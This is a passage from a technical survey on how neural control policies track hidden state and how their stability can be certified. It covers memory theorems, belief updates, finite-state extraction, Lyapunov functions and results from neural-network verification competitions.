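| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, by contrast, the distance is still at least 0.89 when the agent arrives at step 10.

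### The gridworld test

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small gridworld, where a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The agent is given the end of one arm as its goal. In one regime the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The table shows average success over eight training runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
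| Last three observations and the actions between them | 88% |
| Recurrent network, observations only | 75% |
| Recurrent network, observations and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told the regime | 100% |
| Recurrent network, also told the regime | 78% |

The agent without memory succeeded less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals at the fork, which often kept the agent from settling on a branch. A recurrent network that was given the regime still succeeded no more than 78% of the time, so missing information does not explain the recurrent networks' failures.

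The researchers then trained a linear classifier to identify the regime from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor reveals the regime. After agents with memory had tried an arm and returned, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time, while its accuracy for the agent without memory stayed at 50%.

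These results fit the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem does not apply to this gridworld. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each regime, which passes the fork only once. An agent that does not know the regime has the same memory in both regimes on its first visit, so it cannot come close enough to the best value to meet the theorem's condition. The separation appeared only on return visits, which the best policy never makes. A more direct test would place a visible clue to the regime in the corridor and make the wrong arm impossible to leave.

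A second theorem in the paper shows that if the memory is sufficient to predict the values of suitable one-step test goals, a decoder can approximately recover from it a full model of local dynamics, meaning where each action leads. This assumption is close to the conclusion, because those values are themselves predictions about the next state. In the gridworld, a decoder trained on the recurrent network that saw only observations predicted the next position at the fork with 17% error, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

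### Regimes that switch during an episode

All these results assume that some part of the environment stays fixed. Richens and colleagues assume that transition probabilities never change, and Nayebi's method for recovering those probabilities relies on the same assumption. Yamin and colleagues allow the regime to differ between episodes but not to change within one. Neither setting covers a robot that drives from a dry floor onto ice halfway through a delivery.

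Nayebi's memory theorem gives a partial answer. If regimes switch at random according to a fixed rule, the current regime counts as a hidden part of the state, and the theorem applies. Suppose there are two regimes, the chance of a switch is 10% at each step, and the agent has seen clear evidence of the current regime. One step later, the regime is the same with probability 0.9, and an agent that has discarded the evidence has a regret of at least 0.44, averaged over the two regimes it might have seen. After ten steps without further evidence, the probability is 0.55 and the minimum regret is about 0.10. After twenty steps, the minimum regret is about 0.01. To keep regret low, the agent must therefore remember recent evidence but can forget old evidence, and how soon it can forget depends on how fast the environment changes.

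This reply depends on the switching rule and the mix of tasks used to measure regret staying the same. When the change follows no fixed rule, theorists usually divide time into stable periods. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) restarts the learner at regular intervals to handle switching rewards. An interval that contains a switch may mix data from before and after the switch, and can add up to its full length to the total regret.

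### Distinctions that no task tests

Low regret requires a policy to separate two situations only if some task has different best actions in them. Nayebi accepts this limit and states the results relative to the chosen family of tasks. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that agents that carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions.

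An agent with low regret on a very broad range of tasks must contain a broad model, but designers may have measured its regret on a much narrower range of tasks than it later faces. If a robot has only ever walked slowly, the best action may be the same on ice and on a dry floor, so its memory need not record which surface it is on. When someone later tells it to run, it may lack that information.

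### Information without a readable form

A policy can contain information that no part of it represents explicitly. For the door with p = 0.3, a designer could store the robot's first action for each value of k in a table, with "flash the light" for k from 0 to 2 and "ring the bell" for k from 3 to 10. An experimenter could recover the estimate 0.3 from the table, although no entry contains that number and the robot never calculates with it. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

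Their method needs only the policy's choices, which they consider an advantage because it works even when a company keeps the network's weights private. When the regimes are hidden, the policy itself can be used to read the memory. The proof by Yamin and colleagues uses the probability that the policy assigns to the actions suited to one regime, which differs between regimes because the memory does. An experimenter could therefore run the policy's final stage on a stored memory and see which action it favours. This would identify the regime without showing where or how the network stores it. The theorem does not guarantee the linear classifier's success in the gridworld, which was an experimental finding.

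Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tasks and store only the distinctions those tasks require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. But the relabelling can be arbitrarily complicated, and trained networks may store much more than they need. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, the basic memory theorems do not limit storage, so a policy that records its entire history can satisfy them. Satisfying them therefore does not guarantee that a trained policy's memory is compact enough to analyse.

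## When a policy's internal state is simple enough to analyse

An analyst can study even a policy whose memory holds hundreds of numbers if a few variables, computed from that memory, are enough to predict its future actions. If h is the memory and z = φ(h) stands for the few variables, two equations have to hold, at least approximately:

u(t) = π̂(y(t), z(t))

z(t+1) = ĝ(z(t), y(t))

The first gives the action, and the second lets the analyst update z without going back to h. z has to do more than predict the current action. If a robot always waits three steps before turning, its action is the same at each of those steps, so z also has to include how many steps it has waited.

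These equations have the same form as the policy's, so z can replace h in the joint state. This may reduce a loop with hundreds of memory variables to one with two or three.

### One number for two hidden regimes

Suppose that a floor is either icy or dry. At each step a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.6 on ice and 0.2 on a dry floor. Let p be the probability of ice given everything observed so far. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the ratio of its probabilities under the two regimes. Taking logarithms turns this into addition. With L = ln(p/(1 − p)),

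L(t+1) = L(t) + ln[P(y | ice)/P(y | dry)].

A slip adds ln 3 to L, and a step without a slip subtracts ln 2.

If the floor can also change between steps, with probability s in either direction, p first becomes (1 − s)p + s(1 − p). The full update is then

L(t+1) = ln[((1 − s)e^L + s)/(s·e^L + 1 − s)] + ln[P(y | ice)/P(y | dry)],

where L on the right is L(t). Switching makes recent evidence count for more. The table starts from even odds.

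| Observations in order | Chance of ice, floor never changes | Chance of ice, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| slip, slip, no slip | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| no slip, slip, slip | 0.82 | 0.82 |

L is all that a policy needs to remember about the floor. L determines p, which determines the chance of a slip at the next step. The next L depends only on the current L and the new observation. By induction, two histories with the same L give the same probabilities for every future sequence of slips. If the robot's visible state is also the same, the best action is the same.

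Actions can affect how much the policy learns. Take the earlier system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), where b is 1.1 or −1.1, and add Gaussian noise with variance σ². If L now stands for the log-odds that b is positive, the update is

L(t+1) = L(t) + 2.2·u(t)·(x(t+1) − x(t))/σ².

The joint state is just (x, L). When u is zero, L does not change, because the policy learns about b only by acting.

A belief over n regimes can be described by n − 1 numbers. If the unknown can take any value, describing the belief may require a whole curve, although in linear systems with Gaussian noise the mean and covariance from a Kalman filter are enough. In other cases, only a few beliefs may be possible. In the b example without noise, the first nonzero action reveals the sign of b, so the belief is always "even odds", "positive" or "negative". *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration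 and Neural Memory* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a class of environments with history-dependent rewards. If the policy can reach only finitely many beliefs, the belief update is a finite machine that one can compute exactly.

#### When a linear memory is enough

When the floor never changes, L is a running sum, which a linear memory can compute from suitably encoded observations. Switching makes the update nonlinear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, show that a linear memory can reproduce the exact log-beliefs whenever the hidden state follows a fixed sequence. If it departs from that sequence with a small probability of order ε, they use a leaky sum, which for the icy floor is

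L(t+1) = (1 − δ)·L(t) + δ·ln[P(y | ice)/P(y | dry)].

A small δ averages out noise, and a large one responds faster to a switch. With a suitable δ, the error rate of the memory's best guess is of order ε·ln(1/ε), the same as with exact Bayesian updating. Zhao and colleagues note that more predictable environments call for eigenvalues closer to the unit circle, meaning a slower leak. In a related result, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) shows that the error in decoding the hidden state falls exponentially when observations nearly identify that state and hidden transitions are deterministic.

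### Information states and their approximations

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call a summary z of the history an information state if it passes two tests:

- Once z and the action are known, the rest of the history does not change the expected reward.
- Once z and the action are known, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of the next z.

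If z passes both tests, as the belief always does, some policy that uses only z does as well as any policy that uses the full history. If a summary fails, the best policy that uses only that summary may have to choose actions at random. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent with no observations and no memory does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability of about 0.39 and the other the rest of the time. Always choosing the same action is worse.

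Real summaries rarely pass exactly. Suppose that z predicts the expected reward to within ε, and the probabilities of the next z to within δ in total-variation distance. Subramanian et al. (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a policy computed as if z were exact loses only a bounded amount. The bound for total variation takes a few lines to derive. Let V̂ be the value computed from z, and let S be the difference between its highest and lowest values. Looking one step ahead adds an error of at most ε + γδS, where γ is the discount factor. Errors at later steps count for less by a factor of γ each time, so they sum to

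error in value ≤ (ε + γδS)/(1 − γ).

The policy's loss can be twice this, because the calculation may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε and δ are both 0.01 and γ is 0.9, S is at most 10 and the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, S can be as large as 100 and the bound rises to 200, which is useless because the total reward cannot exceed 100. For long tasks, the bound is therefore informative only if z is extremely accurate or values differ little between situations. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives similar bounds for cases where the designer knows the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

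A compact information state shows that a small memory could be enough for the task, but not that a trained policy has one. Conversely, a policy with a crude three-state memory can be easy to analyse even though it performs badly.

### Fading memory

Contraction makes a policy's memory simpler to analyse because the effects of past inputs fade. Suppose that each step multiplies the difference between any two memories receiving the same inputs by at most 0.9. After n steps, at most 0.9ⁿ of the difference is left, which is less than 1% after 44 steps. Anything that happened more than 44 steps ago therefore has less than 1% of its original effect on the memory. An analyst who has the last 44 inputs can start from any guess at the memory and reconstruct it with less than 1% of the guess's original error. With a factor of 0.5, this takes 7 inputs, and with 0.99 it takes 459. If the policy has a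 sharp threshold, its actions may be less predictable than its memory, since a 1% difference could change which action it chooses.

Beliefs can fade in the same way. When the floor changes with probability 0.1, each step multiplies the difference between two values of L by at most 0.8. The switching term shrinks the difference, and the new observation adds the same amount to both values. After 21 steps, less than 1% of the difference is left. If the floor never changes, the factor is 1 and old evidence counts forever. So a memory suited to a changing environment is easier to reconstruct from recent inputs than one suited to a constant environment.

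*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) replaces a full history with its last l steps. It assumes that every action and observation multiplies the total variation distance between any two beliefs by at most 1 − ρ. Beliefs that share their last l steps then differ by at most (1 − ρ)ˡ. For ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, values can range from −10 to 10, and the paper's bound on the error in value is 1.8 with 44 steps and 0.005 with 100 steps.

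Anjarlekar and colleagues assume that beliefs move closer together at every step. This assumption is stronger than it looks, and the icy floor violates it. With s = 0.1, if two robots put the chance of ice at 0 and 0.1 and both then observe a slip, their estimates become 0.25 and 0.40, which are further apart. The same beliefs always move closer when measured by L, so an analyst who finds no contraction may only have used the wrong measure of distance. Anjarlekar and colleagues suggest that their results would extend to beliefs that converge over several steps instead of at every step.

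Fading memory limits how far back the analyst has to look, but 44 observations of "slip" or "no slip" can still form about 18 trillion sequences. The state is small only if most of those sequences lead to nearly the same memory.

### Finite machines extracted from networks

Some policies use their continuous memory as if it had only a few states. An analyst can replace that memory with a finite-state machine, which is a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each observation.

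Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed an early method for reducing a neural policy to a finite-state machine. They trained a recurrent network to play a game and recorded its memory and its processed observations. They then trained two more networks to compress these recordings into codes made only of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes. They inserted both networks into the policy so that every memory had to pass through a discrete code, and retrained the policy to match the original's action probabilities. They then ran it, listed the codes that occurred and tabulated the transitions between them. Finally, they used a standard algorithm to merge states that behaved identically.

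The table shows the highest-scoring machine for each of six Atari games, or the smallest where several tied.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| *Freeway* | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| *Bowling* | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| *Boxing* | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| *Breakout* | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

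The machines showed things that were hard to tell from watching the games. The *Pong* policy has one state for each action, and its next state depends only on the current observation, so it makes no real use of memory. The *Bowling* policy does not respond to the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop. The *Breakout* machine lost points because it never pressed the fire button, as the player must after clearing the first board, and the game timed out.

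A small machine can still be hard to read, because a neural network still turns each image into a symbol and the symbols have no labels. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging can also combine states with different meanings, so they start from the unmerged machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's key decisions.

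#### Machines with exact values

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracts finite-state machines from trained networks so that the machines' performance can be calculated exactly. Its two methods treat the network as a black box and record what it does. One merges histories that lead to statistically similar behaviour. The other trains a second network whose memory is always in one of N nodes, with N chosen in advance. Pairing each node with each state of a known environment gives a finite joint state space, and a model checker can then compute the expected reward without simulation.

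| Problem | Environment states | Original network | Machine with 3 nodes | Machine from merging (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.52 (20) |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −51.49 (6) |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 (4) |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 (5) |

Higher values are better in every row. The network's values are estimates from simulation, and the machines' values are exact. The guarantee covers only the machine, so a designer who wants it has to deploy the machine instead of the network.

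Extraction was harder when one policy had to handle a whole family of environments. In an obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between the network and the machine extracted from it grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the restriction to discrete nodes but kept the rest of the extraction the same, the copy matched the network, so the machine's small memory had caused the gap. One would expect this if the network was using its memory to identify its environment as well as its location.

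### Fixed points of the memory

A continuous memory can also be simple because a few fixed points organise its motion. To find them, the analyst holds the input constant and looks for memories that the update leaves unchanged. The analyst starts from many random memories and adjusts each one by gradient descent until the update moves it as little as possible, then groups the results that coincide and applies the eigenvalue test to each point. Besides attractors, the search can find saddles, which have some eigenvalues inside the unit circle and others outside.

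*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) applied state-space analysis to two policies for a simulated four-legged robot, each with 256 memory variables. The policy trained on sequences of 16 steps reliably withstood sideways pushes of about three times the robot's weight, while the one trained on sequences of four steps failed at much smaller pushes.

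| Policy | Attractors | Saddles | Marginal points | When told to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2 | 1 | 0 | stands still |
| Fragile | 2 | 4 | 1 | steps in place |

Directly pushing the robust policy's memory along its direction of travel while the robot walked shifted the timing of the gait, but pushing it at right angles had almost no effect. The memory returned to its normal path within half a gait cycle. This is how a system near an attracting limit cycle should behave, and it suggests that a few variables describe the memory during walking.

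The link between fixed points and robustness is weaker. It rests on a comparison of two training set-ups that differed in the length of the training sequences. Rush and colleagues also found the fixed points with sensory input set to zero, which cuts the policy off from the robot. A policy's behaviour in isolation can mislead. Vyshnegradsky's governor, for example, can oscillate when connected to its engine but settles when driven at any constant speed. The fragile policy kept walking after the researchers set its memory to zero, so its walking seems to depend mainly on current observations, and fixed points of its memory would explain only part of its behaviour.

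### Belief geometry in trained networks

If a network has learned to track a belief, an experimenter may be able to read the belief from its internal activity. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect the belief to have a simple form there, because the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief. In the floor example, the chance of a slip rises in proportion to p, so a network trained to predict observations could benefit from storing p in a form that a linear formula can read. It might also store L, which contains the same information but is not a linear function of p, so an experimenter may need to try both.

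The most extensive recent test used language models as predictors. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. The researchers had designed 30 of these processes, which are therefore unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. At the best layer, linear formulas fitted to 1,000 positions explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in beliefs at 4,000 others. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between positions, the formulas explained almost none of it.

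The researchers then replaced the part of the activity that encoded the belief. Predictions stayed about as good as before when the replacement was appropriate, and became much worse when it encoded an unrelated belief. This is evidence that the models use the belief information rather than merely contain it. However, the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on such sequences, whatever their architecture, also preserve the similarities between beliefs.

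These networks did not act on an environment, since their predictions did not affect the next letter. The evidence for policies is narrower. A linear formula recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio from *RAPTOR*'s memory, and a linear classifier identified the regime in the gridworld of Yamin and colleagues. In both cases the experimenters knew which variable to look for. Other parts of the memory might also affect the actions, even when one variable can be decoded successfully. To use the decoded variables as a tractable state, an analyst would have to show that they predict both the policy's future actions and their own next values.

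### What makes the analysis intractable

Many neural policies are built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so within each piece the analyst can use ordinary linear methods. The difficulty is the number of pieces. A single layer of n units with d inputs can have up to

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For 100 units, that is 166,751 with three inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

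Running the loop multiplies the pieces further. Two ReLU units are enough to build the rule

x(t+1) = 2·relu(x(t)) − 4·relu(x(t) − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It has two pieces on that range. Two steps of the rule have four pieces and 20 steps have more than a million. These counts are maxima for an analysis that has to cover every state, and an ordinary run may visit only a few pieces.

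In 2001, Vincent Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every continuous piecewise-linear system with three state variables, whether all trajectories converge to zero. These systems can simulate any computer program by storing its data in the digits of their state variables, so a general stability test would also solve the halting problem. Vyshnegradsky's engine also has three state variables, but its equations are linear, so a complete stability test exists. The theorem rules out a method that works for every piecewise-linear system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular neural policy is stable.

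Anjarlekar and colleagues cite a proof that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Hudák and colleagues note that over an unlimited time the best policy may need infinite memory, and that whether any policy reaches a given value is undecidable in general. These results concern finding the best policy. Evaluating a given policy with finitely many internal states in a known finite environment only requires solving linear equations. An analyst may therefore be able to calculate a policy's performance exactly but not its regret, which depends on how well the best policy performs.

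### Outside the training range

When the environment changes, an extracted description can fail because it no longer matches the policy, or because it still matches a policy whose memory no longer matches the environment.

The *Breakout* machine failed in the first way. Koul and colleagues had added random actions to vary their recordings, but the recordings still captured the cleared board too poorly. A table built from recordings has no entry for a combination of node and observation that never occurred. The node-based method of Hudák and colleagues fills in every combination, but some entries come from inputs the copy was never trained on. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that the network's own training biases any test of an extraction's quality. Readouts can fail too. Balcells and colleagues fitted a formula to the beliefs for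 one process, and it gave good readings for similar processes but poor ones for dissimilar processes.

The floor example illustrates the second kind of failure. Suppose a policy tracks L exactly, assuming the floor is always icy or always dry, and the robot moves onto a wet floor where its wheels slip 40% of the time. Slips and non-slips now nearly cancel on average, so L wanders. After 100 steps from even odds, there is about an 84% chance that the policy will assign more than 90% probability to ice or to a dry floor, though the floor is neither. The one-number update still predicts every action correctly, but L no longer carries the information the task requires.

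If an analyst proves from the weights that the memory contracts by a factor of 0.9 for every possible input, the 44-step rule holds in any environment. A factor measured along recorded runs applies only to similar inputs. An analyst can test a finite machine or a readout by running the network in the changed environment and comparing its actions with those the machine or readout predicts. Hudák and colleagues' results suggest choosing the changes deliberately. In one family of drone problems, they trained a network on randomly chosen members and extracted a machine from it. On the worst member of the family, the machine did far worse than the network had done on the training members. Training on the worst cases found so far made the gap much smaller.

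## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

Eigenvalues determine what happens to small deviations, but a designer usually also wants to know how large a deviation the loop can recover from. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that can determine this without computing trajectories. It generalises an argument about energy. Friction drains a swinging pendulum's energy until the pendulum hangs at rest, and we can conclude this without solving its equations of motion. A Lyapunov function replaces energy in this argument, so the method also applies to systems that have no physical energy.

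### Why a decreasing function proves return

Let x(t+1) = f(x(t)) be the closed loop, with its target at x = 0. For a function V and a number c, the level set is the set of all states where V(x) ≤ c. V is a Lyapunov function on that set if

- V is continuous, zero at the target and positive everywhere else,
- the level set is closed and bounded, and
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the level set except the target.

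A trajectory that starts in the level set can never leave it, because V starts at or below c and only falls. V cannot fall below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the region where V is between L and c. V drops at every step from this region, and since the region is closed and bounded and f is continuous, the drop has a smallest value m > 0. After more than c/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and the state returns to the target.

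The level set therefore lies inside the region of attraction, which contains every starting state from which the system returns to its target.

For example, take the earlier policy u = −0.5x and an environment that pushes large deviations away more strongly, x(t+1) = 1.2x + 0.1x³ + u. The closed loop is

x(t+1) = 0.7x + 0.1x³.

Its eigenvalue at zero is 0.7, so small deviations die out. With V = x²,

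V(x(t+1)) = (0.7 + 0.1x²)²·x²,

which is smaller than x² exactly when 0.7 + 0.1x² < 1, or |x| < √3 ≈ 1.73. At √3 the loop has another fixed point, and beyond it deviations grow, so in this case the method finds the whole region of attraction. A start at 1.70 shrinks to 0.57 after ten steps, while a start at 1.75 grows to about 14.

With a badly chosen V, the proof may cover a much smaller region or none. For the stable matrix A₁ from the switching example, x₁² + 5x₂² is a valid Lyapunov function but x₁² + x₂² is not, because a single step can raise its value from 1 to 4. Failing to find a V therefore does not prove that a loop is unstable.

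If the loop is linear and stable, an analyst can always compute a quadratic V by solving a set of linear equations. For nonlinear loops, theorems guarantee that a suitable V exists under broad conditions, but they usually don't provide a way to build it. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) write in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that nobody has a general automatic method.

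### Training a policy and its certificate together

A neural network can represent V. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a policy and a candidate V together. They then used a solver, dReal, to find states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, and continued training with those states added to the data. Training stopped once the solver proved that no violations remained outside a small region around the target. dReal could handle only small networks in reasonable time.

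Later methods keep this outline. Wei and colleagues start both networks from the linear-quadratic regulator solution and train them on sampled states. They penalise states where V is not positive or does not fall by a required margin, and reward a V that is high and nearly constant along the edge of the state space, which tends to enlarge the level set.

The Lyapunov conditions can hold at every sampled state and still fail between samples. To prove that they hold everywhere, a verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes a guaranteed bound for each. If a bound is too loose to decide, the verifier splits that box and tries again, a method called branch and bound.

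In the scalar example, the condition is that g(x) = 0.3 − 0.1x² stays positive. Suppose a verifier has to prove this for x between 0 and 1.6, using the fact that the slope of g there is never steeper than 0.32. At the midpoint, 0.8, g is 0.236. No point in the interval is more than 0.8 away, so g is at least 0.236 − 0.32 × 0.8 = −0.02, which is too low to prove that g is positive. If the verifier splits the interval in half and repeats the calculation, the lower bounds are 0.156 on the left half and 0.028 on the right. Both are positive, so the proof is complete.

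A tighter bound can avoid the split. The slope at the midpoint is −0.16, and it changes at a rate of 0.2, so g is at least 0.236 − 0.16 × 0.8 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.044. Wei and colleagues use bounds of this kind, and some with an extra term. They build the networks so that the slope never exceeds a chosen limit, which lets them bound the curvature too.

The main obstacle is the number of boxes. Cutting each side into ten pieces gives 100 boxes when the number of state variables, n, is two, and 100 million when it is eight. In the worst-case analysis by Wei and colleagues, making the answer ten times more precise multiplies the limit on the number of boxes by 10ⁿ with the simple bound and by 10^(n/2) with the tighter one. At n = 8, the tighter bound reduces this factor from 100 million to 10,000, but the factor still grows exponentially with n.

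*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, a 2024 paper by Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang, describes a training method that improves guaranteed bounds over whole boxes, not just values at single points, and splits the boxes that remain difficult. The resulting networks are easier to verify because training has already improved the bounds that the verifier will compute.

### Run times and certified regions

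The table gives the time Wei and colleagues needed to verify that V decreases, their slowest check. V is a two-layer network in each case.

| System | State variables | dReal | New verifier, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 16 minutes, or over 1 hour | 0.7 seconds |
| Wheeled robot following a path | 2 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 2 minutes, or over 1 hour | 1.3 seconds |
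| Pole on a cart | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| Factory robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

Part of the difference comes from hardware, because dReal runs only on CPUs. Without a GPU, the new verifier took about two hours on the quadrotor and did not finish the arm in 12 hours. The pendulum took less than a second with or without one. Larger networks also take longer to verify. With four layers instead of two, verifying the pole on a cart took 78 seconds.

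For the pendulum, the certified region covered 72% to 75% of the states considered, which included every angle, and angular velocities up to 3 radians per second. The linear-quadratic regulator's region covered 23%, and that of neural Lyapunov control, an older neural method, covered 29%. For the wheeled robot, the figures were 62% to 64%, 51% and 44% respectively. Neural Lyapunov control's region was smaller than the linear-quadratic regulator's there, so a neural certificate does not automatically give a larger region.

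Because these proofs allow for a persistent disturbance, they guarantee only that the state enters a neighbourhood of the target and stays there, not that the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright. V has to decrease only outside a ball of radius 0.3 around the target, measured in radians and radians per second together, and the guaranteed neighbourhood is somewhat larger than this ball. In simulations from 200 points on the edge of the certified region, the state settled within 0.05 of the target, closer than the proofs guarantee, after 9.65 seconds on average.

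### The verification competitions

An annual competition has compared neural-network verifiers since 2020, and on standardised hardware since 2021. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its Lyapunov benchmark, which uses the vertical-plane quadrotor with six state variables. The benchmark's designers trained the policy and V with certified training. Each of the 80 problems covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. A tool must either prove that the stability condition holds throughout the ring or find a state that violates it.

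In 2025, only the verifier α,β-CROWN solved any of these problems, and it solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. Its developers also reported that a new technique for discarding parts of boxes had cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. The 2026 results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

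| Tool | Proofs | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NNV and PyRAT found most of the violations but proved nothing. Unlike a violation, which requires only one bad state, a proof has to cover every state.

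The perfect scores are weak evidence about policies trained only for reward. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, and the training method is meant to produce networks that suit the kind of bounds α,β-CROWN computes. The network also has only 275 parameters, while even *RAPTOR*'s small quadrotor policy has 2,084. The 12 violations show that training alone had not made V valid everywhere in the tested range.

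A related benchmark tests safety certificates, which prove that a system stays in a safe set but not that it returns to a target. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, and half of the certificates were invalid.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 properties that the designers knew were false. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

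### Other kinds of certificate

#### Quadratic constraints

An analyst can replace each activation function with an inequality instead of splitting boxes. The output y of ReLU or tanh lies between zero and the input v, so y·(v − y) ≥ 0. The analyst looks for a quadratic V that decreases for every y the inequalities allow. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

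Suppose the policy is u = −tanh(x) and the environment is x(t+1) = 1.2x + u. The inequality allows u = 0, which would let the deviation grow by 20% per step, so the proof fails. But for |x| below about 5, tanh(x) is larger in size than 0.2x. With this bound added to the proof, x is multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 1 at each step, so x² decreases. The region cannot be much larger, because the policy's output never exceeds 1 in size, and at x = 5 the environment adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 per step. The method is more conservative for a network with many units, because it allows combinations of outputs that the network could never produce.

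#### Semialgebraic methods

These methods work with polynomial equations and inequalities. In the cubic example,

V(x) − V(f(x)) = 0.01·x²·(17 + x²)·(3 − x²).

The part before the last bracket is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and the whole expression is positive wherever 0 < x² < 3. A computer can search for such factorisations. ReLU can also be written exactly with polynomial constraints, since y = relu(v) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y·(y − v) = 0. The drawback is that the matrix needed to write a general fourth-degree polynomial as a sum of squares grows from 66 rows for 10 variables to 5,151 for 100.

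#### Stability by construction

Some architectures guarantee stability whatever weights training produces. For example, in the environment x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + u(t), any policy that outputs zero at the target and whose slope never exceeds 0.29 in size shrinks every deviation by at least 1% per step. But a policy under this limit could not stabilise the environment if the coefficient a rose from 0.7 to 1.6, because that requires a slope of at least 0.6 in size. An architecture can also guarantee part of the certificate. Wei and colleagues mention networks that make V positive by design, which leaves only its decrease to verify.

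#### Systems with chance

In a random environment, V may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. Suppose V = x², where x is the deviation, and each step multiplies x by either 1.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. V then falls by 10% per step on average, because (1.44 + 0.36)/2 = 0.9. By a standard inequality, the probability that V ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. If x starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 100. If large random shocks never stop, this kind of proof may only limit the chance of failure within a given time.

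### What a proof covers

A stability proof applies to a model, a region and a class of disturbances. For the pendulum, the model combines equations that use a known mass and length with a policy that observes both state variables exactly. The region is the certified level set, and the disturbances are torques below a stated size.

The proof covers observation noise or a delay in the policy's response only if the designer adds it to the model. If the policy has a memory, V has to depend on the joint state of the environment and the memory, so a network with 256 memory variables requires a V with far more inputs than the eight-variable arm does. An analyst could replace the memory with a few variables that predict the policy's actions, but would then have to treat the approximation error as a disturbance.

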